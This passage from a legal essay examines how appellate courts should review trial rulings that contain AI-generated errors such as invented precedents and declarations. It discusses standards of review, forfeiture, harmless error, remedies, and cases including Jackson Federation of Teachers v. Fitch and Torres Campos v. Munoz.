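A higher court cannot work out how an error happened from a short disclosure like McNall's. The court would also need any order that the judge has since replaced. In the Mississippi case, the appeals judges had to get Wingate's first order from the state because it had been removed, PJ Media reports. The record should also include the tool's name and version, the prompts, and the outputs, since the court may be unable to reproduce the outputs later. It should list the checks, including who looked up each authority and in which database.

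Schlegel's procedure for chambers already produces some of this. His staff write down the tool's mistakes and tick off each check on a list. But he designed the procedure to improve later work, so his prompt library keeps the prompts that worked well, while a reviewing court would want the one that produced the false case. The High Court of Kerala, in India, directs its courts to keep an audit of every use of AI and of how a person verified the result.

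Such a record could discourage judges from typing candid questions into an approved tool, or push them towards private accounts that the court does not log. One compromise would be to seal the record until the appeal period ends, and let a higher court request only the part about a particular false citation or fact.

### The rule against probing a judge's mind

American law makes it hard to get this record from a judge who does not volunteer it. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents challenged his order, and a lower court let them question him about how he had studied the case record and which subordinates he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lower court should not have allowed these questions. The Court reasoned that questioning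 a judge in this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility", and that an official who decides cases much as a judge does deserves the same protection.

It seems unsettled whether this mental-process rule covers an AI tool's logs. The agents in *Morgan* had stressed that the Secretary disregarded a memorandum from one of his officials. If a chatbot is like a subordinate, its output resembles that memorandum, and the judge's prompts resemble her side of a conversation with a clerk.

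Courts have considered similar questions about litigants. Inside Class Actions (2026) describes *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal court in California held that lawyers' prompts deserve protection because they can reveal the lawyers' mental impressions. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a Michigan magistrate judge refused to make a woman representing herself disclose her ChatGPT use, partly for the same reason, according to a summary written by GPT-5 in Charlotin's database. But Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* a Connecticut federal court let the other side obtain the prompts an expert witness used to narrow a set of documents, because they were part of the expert's method.

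A judge who tests a tentative view on a chatbot resembles the lawyers in *Tremblay*. If she has it choose which exhibits she reads, she is more like the expert. But these cases concern what litigants must disclose to each other, and courts will probably protect judges more. The argument for access is strongest for facts that reveal no reasoning, such as the name of the tool and whether anyone ran a citation check. A published order is also not part of the court's private deliberations.

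Another possible limit comes from the government's argument in *United States v. Morgan*. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official report of the case, the government stressed that the Secretary's record was "in all respects regular on its face". An order that cites nonexistent cases is not, but the Court did not make a regular record a condition. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), it said that courts may question administrators after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. A judge who overlooks a false citation has usually been careless, which falls short of that standard. A party should therefore expect to build its objection from the ruling and the record alone.

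### Steps for the losing party

The party should first save the ruling exactly as the court filed it, since the judge may replace it. The party should then look up every authority it cites and compare the ruling's facts with the record, preferably the same day.

The next step is a motion asking the judge to clarify, correct or reconsider the ruling. Mississippi's lawyers filed one to correct the docket, preserve the record and obtain clarification, and attached the order that Wingate had removed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) links to it. The party should name each false authority or fact in the motion and say where it searched.

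A corrected ruling needs the same check as the original. By 30 July 2025, a week after Wingate replaced his order, a newspaper and the blog had noted that the new version cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Yet the appeals court's opinion, quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), describes a false citation in that version, apparently the same one, as discovered at oral argument more than a year later.

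The deadlines for objecting are short. In American federal civil cases, a party has 28 days to ask the judge to alter a judgment and normally 30 days to appeal. A timely request to alter the judgment restarts the time for appeal, but a request that only seeks clarification may not, so a party that waits for the judge's answer could miss the deadline to appeal. In a California trial without a jury, the losing side also has ten days after the tentative decision to request a statement of decision, which explains the factual and legal basis of the ruling.

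The party also needs a transcript or an agreed summary of the hearing. Torres had neither, so the appeals judges refused to consider his separate argument about the legal test for pet custody.

In *H. C.*, the mother's lawyer pointed out before the judge ruled that *Enrique M.* did not exist and that the father's brief had misstated the statute. The judge adopted both errors anyway, and the lawyer's objection made them very hard to excuse. The judge also never answered the mother's request for a statement of decision. The appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the case to a different judge.

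### Forfeiture in *Torres Campos v. Munoz*

Torres's lawyer had two chances to find the fake cases. Munoz's written statement cited *Twigg* before the September 2024 hearing, and the lawyer replied without questioning it. She then included *Twigg* and a second fictitious case, *Teegarden*, in the order the court told her to draft. Torres first objected to them about a year later, in the appeals court.

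The appeals judges agreed that the trial court had erred, holding that a court abuses its discretion if it relies "in material part" on fictional cases. But they let the order stand because Torres had forfeited the point, both by submitting the draft and by failing to object. The forfeiture rule gives the trial court a chance to fix a mistake easily, and stops a party from saving an objection for appeal. The judges had discretion to overlook the forfeiture but declined, because doing so would effectively have excused the lawyer's failure to verify the citations. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that they fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000, though Munoz kept the result.

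This reasoning is weaker than it looks. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Torres's lawyer noticed the fake cases and kept quiet, so there was no apparent tactic to deter. Torres lost his objection for failing to check the citations, but the trial court should have checked them too and did not. Eight days after the decision, the judges added a note that California's standard on verifying AI material appears to apply only when judges or their own staff use AI. They wrote that it was "equally important" for judges who do not use AI to verify citations in proposed orders.

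The best argument for the result is that he submitted the order himself. A party who could overturn an order it drafted would have little reason to check the draft. The judges called the circumstances "highly unusual", so a court could decide differently when the opponent or the judge's clerk introduced the error.

### When nobody objected

Plain error, which some states call fundamental error, is the main exception to forfeiture. In federal criminal cases, the Supreme Court's test in *United States v. Olano* (1993) requires a clear error that affected the party's substantial rights, which usually means it probably changed the outcome. The appeals court may then correct the error if it seriously harms the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the courts. Appeals courts apply the exception more sparingly in civil cases.

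Citing a nonexistent case is among the clearest legal errors, and a ruling based on one plainly harms the reputation of the courts. Showing that the error changed the outcome is much harder. The family court might have refused Torres his visits even without *Twigg*, since it also found that he had no substantial relationship with the dog.

Mixon (2026), in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, would remove that difficulty by making fabricated authority a ground for reversal whether or not it did harm. But if his rule covered errors that nobody had raised, it would reward a lawyer who found a fake case and saved it for the appeal.

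A better rule would depend on who could have stopped the error. Forfeiture is fair to a party who knew about the error, and defensible for one who drafted the order. It makes little sense when a fake case first appears in a ruling written in chambers, because the party had no earlier chance to object. That party should not lose the objection just for missing the deadline for reconsideration. People without lawyers deserve particular leniency, since many have no access to a legal database. For the cases in between, such as *Torres*, an appeals court could vacate the order and make the careless lawyer pay for the new hearing.

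## Choosing the standard of review

A party who objected in time, or who can show plain error, still has to persuade a higher court that the ruling was wrong. This is harder when the higher court must defer more to the judge who made the ruling, so lawyers often argue about the standard of review before they address the mistake.

### Three standards and the reasons for them

American courts choose a standard largely by asking which court is better placed to answer the question. For a question of law, such as what a statute means, that is normally the appellate court. Its judges usually sit in threes, read briefs focused on a few legal points, and have more time to think than a trial judge in the middle of a hearing. Their answer also binds the courts below, which keeps the law consistent. Appellate courts therefore review legal questions de novo, deciding them afresh. In *Salve Regina College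 v. Russell* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on advantages like these when it told a federal appeals court to stop deferring to a local judge's reading of Rhode Island law.

De novo review also applies when a trial judge decides a case on the written record because the important facts are not in dispute. The trial judge has heard no witnesses, and the appellate judges can read everything the trial judge read. The Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, used this standard in an employee's suit against United Airlines.

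Appellate courts defer much more to findings of fact made after a trial. The trial judge sees a witness hesitate or change his story when pressed, and little of that appears in a transcript. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court added that trial judges become skilled at fact-finding through practice, and that repeating their work on appeal would take a lot of effort and improve accuracy very little. An appellate court therefore overturns a finding only for clear error, which means it is firmly convinced that the trial judge made a mistake. If the evidence supports two views, the trial judge's choice between them cannot be clear error.

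Some questions have a range of acceptable answers, such as whether to postpone a hearing or where to set a sentence between two and six years. Appellate courts review these for abuse of discretion and normally accept any answer within the range. But a judge who misunderstood the law or relied on a clearly mistaken fact has abused her discretion even if the answer looks reasonable, as the Supreme Court held in *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990). The Fifth Circuit (2025) called its review of injunctions "segmented" for this reason. It reviews the overall decision for abuse of discretion, the underlying facts for clear error, and the law de novo.

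### A finding that nobody made

Suppose two drivers each testify that they had a green light. The judge asks a chatbot to draft findings from the transcript, and it writes that the first driver was more convincing. If the judge watched both drivers, thought about it and agrees, the finding is hers and deserves the usual deference. If she signs without thinking about it, the reason for deferring no longer applies, because she has not used what she saw and the chatbot had only the transcript, which the appellate judges also have. Deference would not avoid duplicated effort either, because no judge has done the work yet.

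Deference should depend on whether the judge decided the question, and her use of a tool matters only as evidence of whether she did. A judge who has software add up 300 invoices and then checks the total against the exhibits has made a finding in the ordinary way.

*Anderson* weakens the argument for stricter review of AI drafts. The trial judge had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the findings, and the appeals court examined them more closely for that reason, but the Supreme Court said it should have applied the usual clear-error standard. The trial judge had already announced and explained his decision, let the losing side respond to the draft, and changed it before signing. The Supreme Court relied on these steps to conclude that the findings were his own. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), where a federal judge had adopted one side's proposed opinion almost word for word,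 the appeals court in Philadelphia sent the case back. An AI draft that a judge signed without reading is closer to *Bright*.

Even when there is no basis for deference, appellate judges are poorly placed to decide which driver to believe, because they did not see the drivers testify either. The trial judge is still the best person to decide that, so in most cases the appellate court should set aside the ruling and have her make the finding. If she no longer remembers the testimony well enough, another hearing may be necessary.

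Federal law already works roughly like this when a human assistant finds the facts. When a trial judge sends part of a case to a special master, the judge must normally decide any objection to the master's factual findings afresh, and the appeals court then reviews the judge's decision. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed a judge to accept a magistrate's view of the witnesses without hearing them again, but only because the judge still had to make the final decision on the record. A tool's findings deserve at least as much scrutiny from the trial judge as a magistrate's, since the magistrate, unlike the tool, heard the witnesses.

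### Judge Schlegel's proposal

In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Louisiana appellate judge Schlegel sees a strong argument for appellate courts to review findings of fact and rulings on objections and evidence de novo wherever AI was involved. He also asks whether they should review damages de novo when an AI system calculated or recommended them.

Schlegel's main reason for questioning deference to AI is that nobody can examine how the system reached its answer. A judge can explain how she weighed the evidence, and a higher court can test her explanation, but even a language model's developers may not understand how it produced its output. The training data may also contain historical bias, and appellate courts normally have no access to that data. Schlegel adds that the usual reasons for deference, such as the trial judge's chance to observe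 the witnesses, may not fully apply.

The question applies only when the bot made the decision, and in that case Schlegel is right that nothing justifies deference. But his proposal also covers decisions in which AI only played a role, and in most of those the judge made her own choice, which the appellate court can review.

Human judges can be opaque too, which weakens the argument from opacity. In the war-crimes experiment, judges' decisions varied with how sympathetic the defendant was, but their written reasons did not mention it. Appellate courts handle this by checking the stated reasons against the law and the record, and they can check reasons drafted by a model the same way. De novo review has one advantage over that method. If a biased model influenced a close judgment call without leaving a visible mistake, a panel that decides the question itself removes that influence without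 having to discover the bias. This would not work if the panel took its own draft from a similar model.

Schlegel's proposal is less radical in Louisiana than it would be in a federal court. The state's constitution lets its appellate courts review facts as well as law in civil cases. Under *Evans v. Lungrin* (1998), a child-custody case, if a legal error has corrupted the fact-finding and the record is complete, the appellate court normally stops deferring to the trial court and decides the case itself. A Louisiana panel could plausibly treat reliance on an invented case as such an error. In countries where a first appeal can reopen the facts, much of what he proposes already happens.

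### What wider review would cost

Schlegel acknowledges that his proposal would increase appellate courts' workload and could slow them down. Hasday (2025), in an article on appellate procedure, quotes the economic test of Richard Posner, a retired appeals judge and father of the Posner who ran the GPT experiments. Under that test, a procedure should minimize the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the system.

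De novo review of facts could increase both the number of wrong findings and the work of review. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AI-assisted findings are wrong in a way that clear-error review would miss, and that a panel deciding afresh corrects half of them. If the panel also overturns 11 of the 980 correct findings, it leaves one more error than it started with, after reading 1,000 trial records. A panel working from transcripts could easily disagree with a sound finding about one time in a hundred. De novo review does better when more of the findings are wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 were wrong, the panel would correct 100 at the same rate, and would still reduce the total number of errors if it overturned as many as 99 of the 800 correct findings.

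The proposal would also cover many cases if "involved" means any use of AI. Most of the federal judges who answered the December 2025 survey had used at least one AI tool in their work, often just the AI features in Westlaw. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, expects "using AI" to become hard to separate from ordinary legal research as legal databases add AI models. He also points out that judges have relied on clerks for about 140 years. No American court reviews a finding afresh just because a clerk drafted it.

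If appellate courts reviewed AI-assisted findings de novo, a judge who disclosed that AI helped with her findings would lose the deference of clear-error review, while a colleague who used the same tool and said nothing would keep it. Since most courts let judges decide whether to disclose AI use, judges would probably disclose it less often. This seems the most damaging objection to de novo review, because the other safeguards depend on knowing when a tool was used.

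If the judge does not disclose whether she used AI, the losing party must prove that she did. The mental-process rule will usually prevent the parties from questioning her, so they would argue about clumsy phrasing and the results of detection programs. Losing parties would have a strong incentive to make this argument, because success would get them a fresh decision on the facts.

In many cases the existing standards of review would be enough. An appellate court already decides legal questions afresh, so it would not defer to a trial judge's reliance on a fake precedent. A factual finding supported only by a document outside the record is clearly erroneous. A criminal sentence or an injunction that depends on either error is an abuse of discretion.

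Existing standards do miss the finding about the green light. Some evidence supports it, so it isn't clearly wrong, but no judge made it. That gap is much narrower than Schlegel's proposal, and a rule about whether a judge made the finding would cover it better than a rule about software.

### Deference that a judge has to earn

One such rule would make deference depend on a record of checking. American courts have long treated government agencies' opinions similarly. In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the Supreme Court said that the weight of an agency's opinion depends partly on how thoroughly the agency considered the question. A trial judge who used AI on a disputed finding could note which testimony she relied on, why she believed it, and who compared the draft with the transcript. The appellate court would then review the finding for clear error. If the judge admitted using AI on the finding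 but had no such note, the court would ask her to make the finding properly.

This gives a judge who used AI more reason to record what she did, but it could also produce boilerplate. A note such as "the court has independently reviewed the draft" is easy to paste in and would be no more informative than the identical warning on every COMPAS report, so the note would have to refer to particular evidence. A judge who didn't disclose her use of AI would also still get full deference unless the ruling revealed it.

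Under section 529 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, an appeal court must accept the trial court's findings unless concrete indications raise doubts about whether they are correct or complete, and make a new finding necessary. This rule does not depend on anyone admitting anything. An invented affidavit would be a good example of such an indication. A fabricated precedent is a less clear example because it concerns law, but it suggests that nobody read the draft carefully and might justify a closer look at the facts in the same draft. For an American court, combining the German test with the usual American remedy of sending the case back seems better than Schlegel's rule. It would apply whether a person or a machine caused the mistake, and it would not affect most appeals. It would still miss a false finding in a draft with no visible errors.

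Ehrlich describes a practice that could catch some errors before a court rules. One division of the California Court of Appeal, in Riverside, sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal, and they use it to argue the case a month or two later. He reports that the justices sometimes discuss the draft as though none of them had helped write it, probably because a staff attorney wrote it. He imagines a court announcing that AI wrote the tentative opinion and asking the lawyers what it got wrong. A trial court could do the same with proposed findings. A party who receives a draft citing an affidavit she has never seen will object at once, and the judge can fix the error in an afternoon. But the practice gives the parties more work, and those without lawyers would find it hardest to use.

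### Did the error matter?

An error alone is normally not enough to overturn a ruling. American courts disregard harmless errors, partly because a long trial rarely goes perfectly and a retrial is expensive. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a fraud case, the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the error substantially swayed the judgment, not merely whether there was enough evidence without it. If they are left in grave doubt, the conviction cannot stand. In ordinary civil cases, the party who appeals generally has to show that the error did harm.

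When a ruling cites an invented precedent, a reviewing court can ask whether the result was still legally right, or whether the fake case influenced the judge. The answers can differ because a judge may rely heavily on a nonexistent case for a rule that is good law.

If the question is purely legal, only the first answer should matter, because the appellate court can supply the right rule itself. Florida's courts uphold a ruling that reached the right result for the wrong reason, provided the record supports it. They call this the tipsy coachman doctrine, after an old verse about a drunk driver whose carriage still gets home. An appellate court can safely uphold a ruling in the same way if it finds a real case that supports the same rule.

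If the judge had discretion, the appellate court needs to know whether the error influenced her decision, because there may be no single right sentence to compare with the one she gave. Judge Jerry Smith raised this difficulty at the argument in the Mississippi schools case, where the trial judge's earlier restraining order had relied on names and statements that did not exist. Legaltech Monitor (2026) quotes Smith asking the lawyer defending the later injunction whether the court could "be confident that that didn't infect his ultimate reasoning."

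Usually an appellate court cannot be confident that the error made no difference. The judge's assurance that it didn't is weak evidence because she has a reputation to protect. The ruling itself may help show how much the error mattered. A fake case probably had little effect if it appears last in a list of six, but a large one if it is the only authority for the decisive step. But if software wrote the paragraph after the judge had made up her mind, the prominence of a case in the text is weak evidence of what persuaded her. A corrected ruling that reaches the same result, like the one in the CorMedix case, is only slightly stronger evidence, since the judge had already committed herself in public.

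Georgia's courts have avoided the problem. In *Payne*, every justice of the Supreme Court of Georgia agreed to cancel the order denying a new trial, and the two who dissented in part objected only to admonishing the district attorney's office. The court based its decision on the false and misattributed citations and did not ask whether genuine cases would have supported the same order. In the Georgia divorce, the wife argued that two fictitious cases made the order "void on its face", as Akron Legal News (2025) reports. Judge Watkins cancelled it for the more modest reason that his court could not meaningfully review it. This has much the same effect, since the losing party still does not have to prove harm.

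### Errors that need no proof of harm

American courts call a few errors, such as a biased judge, structural and overturn the judgment without asking whether the error affected the outcome. In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), the Supreme Court gave three reasons for treating an error this way: the right protects something other than an accurate result, the effects are too hard to measure, or the error always makes the trial unfair.

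Mixon wants fabricated authority to require reversal every time, and his reason is close to the difficulty of measurement. He argues that appellate review becomes impossible when a decision rests on cases that do not exist. He may well be right about a sentence or a custody order, but he is too pessimistic about pure questions of law, which appellate judges can answer by finding the real cases. His rule would also be hard to adopt in his own state, because California's constitution forbids courts to overturn a judgment unless the error caused a miscarriage of justice. In *F.P. v. Monier* (2017), the state's Supreme Court applied harmless-error review even to a trial judge's wrongful failure to give any statement of decision. If that error can be harmless, one false citation among good ones presumably can be too.

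Signing a draft unread is a better candidate for structural error, because even an accurate draft leaves the party without a judge's decision. In *Gomez v. United States* (1989), a magistrate had presided over jury selection in a felony trial without the authority to do so. The Supreme Court refused to treat the error as harmless, although nobody had shown that the magistrate handled the selection badly. Software has even less authority to decide a case. Proof is again difficult, because a judge who signed a draft unread will seldom say so. An appellate court might reasonably infer that the judge did not read the draft when the order names the wrong parties, misquotes a statute and cites invented witnesses, because hardly anyone who had read it with the file at hand would have signed it.

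The usual argument for harmless error is also weaker here, because a faulty order can often be fixed with a new order, while a faulty jury instruction may require a new trial that recalls every witness. If the judge can reconsider the question in a day, an appellate court has little reason to spend a week guessing what she would have done. Delay still does harm, especially to someone in prison waiting to hear whether the first trial was fair.

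### One ruling under all three standards

Suppose a judge convicts a man of burglary and must sentence him to between two and six years. She gives him five, and her written reasons, which a chatbot helped to draft, contain three problems. They cite a nonexistent precedent to show that she may consider an earlier burglary charge that prosecutors dropped. They rely on an affidavit in which a neighbour says the man threatened her with a crowbar, but no such affidavit is in the record. They also mention his score of 8 out of 10 on a risk tool that nobody has validated in the state.

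Whether a judge may consider a dropped charge is a question of law, so the appellate court researches it afresh. If the state's real cases allow judges to consider dropped charges, the judge got the rule right by luck, and the fake citation did no harm on that point. If they forbid it, she made a legal error, and a sentence that depends on a legal error is an abuse of discretion.

Whether the crowbar threat happened is a question of fact, so an appellate court reviews the finding for clear error. That standard is hard for an appellant to meet, but a finding with no evidence behind it is clearly erroneous. If the neighbour had described the threat in court, the finding could survive even though the affidavit does not exist.

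The score is the hardest to challenge. Judges have discretion over the length of a sentence and may consider nearly anything in setting it, and the lack of local testing doesn't show that the tool is wrong. In a state that follows *Loomis*, the man could argue that the judge used the score to set the length of his sentence, which that case forbids. The judge would answer that she had other reasons, and his challenge might fail. The appellate court would decide afresh whether using the score violated due process, because that is a legal question.

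The court then has to decide whether the errors mattered. If it considers them one at a time, it may miss their combined effect. Suppose that it finds all three to be errors and that each, taken alone, had a 25% chance of having lengthened the sentence. Each was probably harmless. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them lengthened it is

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42

so there is about a 58% chance that at least one did. The real figures are unknowable, and the errors are probably not independent, since a judge who believed in the crowbar would find a high score easier to believe too. But the example shows why a court should judge the effect of the errors together. Five years out of a possible six leaves plenty of room for doubt, and under *Kotteakos* the court should cancel the sentence. If the judge had given the two-year minimum, no error could have made it longer,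 and it would stand.

Schlegel does not mention sentencing, but his reasoning about damages seems to extend to it. The table compares the present standards with his proposal, read to include sentencing.

| Part of the ruling | Standard now | Likely result now | Under Schlegel's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent precedent | De novo | The court finds the real rule and applies it | The same |
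| Missing affidavit | Clear error | The finding fails unless other evidence supports it | The court decides from the record whether the man made the threat |
| Unvalidated score | Abuse of discretion | Using it may be acceptable if other reasons support the sentence | The court decides what weight the score deserves, perhaps none |
| Effect on the sentence | Harmless error | New sentencing if the court is in grave doubt | The court decides what sentence the remaining facts justify, or sends the case back |

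The proposal would matter most for the score, because a panel deciding afresh could disregard it without calling the trial judge unreasonable. It would also remove most of the guesswork about harm, since the panel would no longer ask what the trial judge would have done. On the other two problems, the man would probably win or lose on the same points as now.

Schlegel's proposal looks worse if one fact changes. Suppose the neighbour did testify about the crowbar, the man denied it, and the judge believed her after watching them both, then used the chatbot only to write up that conclusion. Under the proposal, three appellate judges who never saw either witness would decide who was lying, whereas under clear error review they would almost never overturn the finding.

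### Courts that review agencies

Courts have sometimes demanded more information about government agencies' software than about the tools in their own courtrooms. The Dutch government used software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen from farms and other sources would settle on protected nature areas. Officials relied on it to grant permits to livestock farms, and environmental groups challenged those permits. On 17 May 2017, the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that people who cannot see the choices and assumptions in such software face a "black box" and cannot contest the decision on equal terms. It required the responsible ministers to publish those choices, assumptions and data in full, in good time and without being asked. In 2019 the court struck down the nitrogen programme behind the permits on grounds of European environmental law,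 not because of the software.

In the same month as the AERIUS judgment, a federal court in Texas decided *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district could dismiss teachers partly on the basis of scores from a private company's software, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The company kept its code secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information he had. The district admitted that it would not correct a mistake promptly, because changing one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The judge ruled that the teachers could take their due-process claim to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could lead to their dismissal. He did not order the company to reveal its code, reasoning that if the district's policy could not work without secret scoring,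 the remedy was to overturn the policy. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores the teachers could not verify.

That is a better answer to secrecy than telling the defendant he could check the inputs, as Eric Loomis was told. It also avoids the argument about whether a court may force a company to disclose its formula, because the public body that chose a secret tool bears the consequences of the secrecy.

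European courts have continued in this direction. In 2019 Italy's Council of State considered an algorithm that had assigned teachers to posts far from home. It held that the state must make such algorithms knowable and that judges must be able to review them fully. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a cheap phone contract because of a private company's automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the material to a court or regulator, which would decide what she could see.

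American courts also have less freedom to uphold an agency's decision than to uphold a trial court's ruling. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court may uphold an agency's judgment only on the grounds the agency gave, because the legislature entrusted the choice to the agency. An appeals court, by contrast, may affirm a trial court's ruling on a ground the trial judge never mentioned. The reasoning in *Chenery* still fits sentencing and custody fairly well, since the law entrusts those choices to the trial judge. If her stated ground was fictitious, an appeals court following that reasoning would ask her to choose again instead of finding a better ground for her.

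In practice, review of an agency's decision and review of a trial judge's ruling differ in who can answer questions about the software. An agency is a party when its decision is challenged, so the court can order it to produce documents and rule against it if it refuses. A trial judge is not a party to the appeal from her ruling, and the lawyer defending the ruling usually knows no more than the opposing lawyer about what happened in chambers.

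### Courts that review arbitrators

Arbitrators get the most deference. People who agree to arbitration choose a private decision-maker instead of a court, and American courts enforce the award even if the arbitrator got the law or the facts badly wrong. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court may cancel an award only on a few grounds, including fraud, evident partiality, misconduct that harmed a party's rights, and arbitrators exceeding their powers. An award might therefore stand even if it relies on a nonexistent precedent that would get a court ruling reversed on appeal.

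John LaPaglia tried to fit an AI complaint into those grounds after an arbitrator rejected his claims against Valve, which runs the Steam video-game store. In April 2025 he asked a federal court in southern California to cancel the award, in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (LaPaglia, 2025). He argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers and committed misconduct by handing the decision to AI. According to *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, from the Silicon Valley arbitration centre SVAMC, the arbitrator issued the award 15 days after the last briefs, over the Christmas holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past and wanted to finish before a trip.

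LaPaglia's other evidence was poor. The award stated several facts about the games industry that he said were not in evidence, including that the gaming platform Roblox offers horror content. He called this untrue, but Roblox does host horror games, so the sentence is better evidence of outside research than of hallucination. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) recounts that his lawyer's law clerk asked ChatGPT whether AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it replied that the style suggested so. Language models are unreliable at identifying who wrote a text. Valve also pointed out that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it.

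LaPaglia's legal argument relied on *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), in which a federal appeals court cancelled an award because one of the arbitrators had falsely claimed to be a lawyer. The court did not require proof that the impostor had changed the result, since there was no way to tell how much he had influenced the others. LaPaglia wanted the use of a chatbot treated the same way. The analogy is plausible if the software decided the dispute. But an arbitrator can reject what a drafting tool produces, whereas an impostor has a vote, so a court would still have needed to find out what the tool did.

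No court has answered the question in his case. In December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition because the amount in dispute did not exceed the $75,000 threshold for federal jurisdiction. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that legal observers considered it the first case about whether AI-assisted drafting can invalidate an award.

Parties can settle the question in advance. An arbitrator's powers come from the agreement, so the agreement can forbid him to use AI for findings or reasons, or require him to show the parties any output he relies on. If he ignored such a term, it would be much easier to argue that he exceeded his powers than under an agreement like LaPaglia's, which called only for a neutral arbitrator and a written decision with reasons.

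## Correcting the ruling and holding the judge to account

A higher court that finds an AI error in a ruling must still choose a remedy, which can range from changing a word to holding the trial again. More severe remedies place a greater burden on the parties, including those who did nothing wrong. The judge who issued the ruling can correct a slip or withdraw the whole text without waiting for an appeal. The higher court orders the other remedies in the table.

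| Remedy | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a clerical slip | The text does not record what the judge decided | A judge awards $12,000 and the order reads $21,000 |
| Withdraw and reissue openly | A court finds false material in its own ruling | The CorMedix opinion |
| Affirm despite the error | The error did no harm, or the party lost the right to object | *Torres Campos v. Munoz* |
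| Vacate and remand | The error may have affected a choice that belongs to the trial judge | *Payne v. State* |
| Send the case to another judge | The first judge seems unlikely to reconsider with an open mind | *H. C. v. Contreras* |
| Annul the proceedings | The fault reached the trial itself, so new reasons cannot cure it | A key witness testified through faulty translation software |

American federal judges correct slips under Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. In *Dura-Wood Treating v. Century Forest Industries* (1982), the Fifth Circuit limited the rule to mechanical mistakes that a copyist might make. Citing an invented affidavit is not such a mistake, because there is no real affidavit that the judge meant to cite, and removing the citation changes the grounds of the ruling.

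A judge who withdraws a ruling should keep the old version on the docket, marked as withdrawn, and list what has changed. She should also explain why the result still follows without the false material, or hear the parties again if it may not. In a December 2024 order in a dispute over the Buckeye Trust, the Bengaluru bench of India's tax appeals tribunal relied on nonexistent judgments. The tribunal soon recalled the order and chose to hear the case again.

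When a higher court affirms a ruling despite a fake citation, it should name the fake case in its opinion so that nobody else cites it. When it vacates and remands, the case normally goes back to the same judge, who already knows the evidence. A new judge would need time to learn the case, and a new trial would also take up the witnesses' time.

### *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

In April 2025 Mississippi passed H.B. 1193, which bars public schools from requiring diversity training, keeping diversity offices or discussing a list of "divisive concepts". Teachers, students, parents and activists sued, and on 20 July Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order against the law. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports the errors that the appeals court later found in that order. The order wrongly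 named eleven plaintiffs and two defendants, and it attributed four phrases to the statute that are not in it, including "critical race theory". It claimed without evidence that three colleges had already cancelled programmes. It also relied on declarations by four people who were absent from the record and, in the words of Judge Jerry Smith, "may not even exist".

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. The next day Wingate replaced the order with a corrected one that carried the original date and no explanation. The state asked him to restore the original to the docket as a superseded order, and on 1 August he refused. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he relied on Rule 60(a) and said the change corrected inadvertent errors without altering the substance. Mississippi's attorney general, Lynn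 Fitch, argued that Wingate could not reverse a ruling merely by deleting it (The Washington Times, 2025). Her office had attached a copy of the original to a motion, and Smith later called his court "lucky" that it had.

The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appellate decision. Mississippi Today had searched for the case that July and could not find it. In August, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that blocks a law while the lawsuit continues. The injunction incorporated the corrected order by reference, which made the nonexistent case part of the ruling on appeal.

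Wingate first explained the errors in a letter on 21 October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to him. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the docket. That may have been the clerk's purpose, but the invented parties and declarations cannot have come from the docket. Wingate explained that he had called the mistakes "clerical" because they came from a failure to confirm information and did not affect the core legal reasoning. That explanation is hard to accept for a restraining order, since a judge may issue one only on evidence of imminent serious harm, and the false declarations and cancelled programmes looked like such evidence.

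His better reason for removing the first order was that he feared people, including litigants without lawyers, would cite it. A notice of withdrawal at the top of the order would have met that concern and kept the record complete. He pointed out that no policy covered how to mark an opinion whose substance had changed, and courts could easily adopt one. He did not mention *Cousins* in the letter, though the corrected order, by then three months old, cited it.

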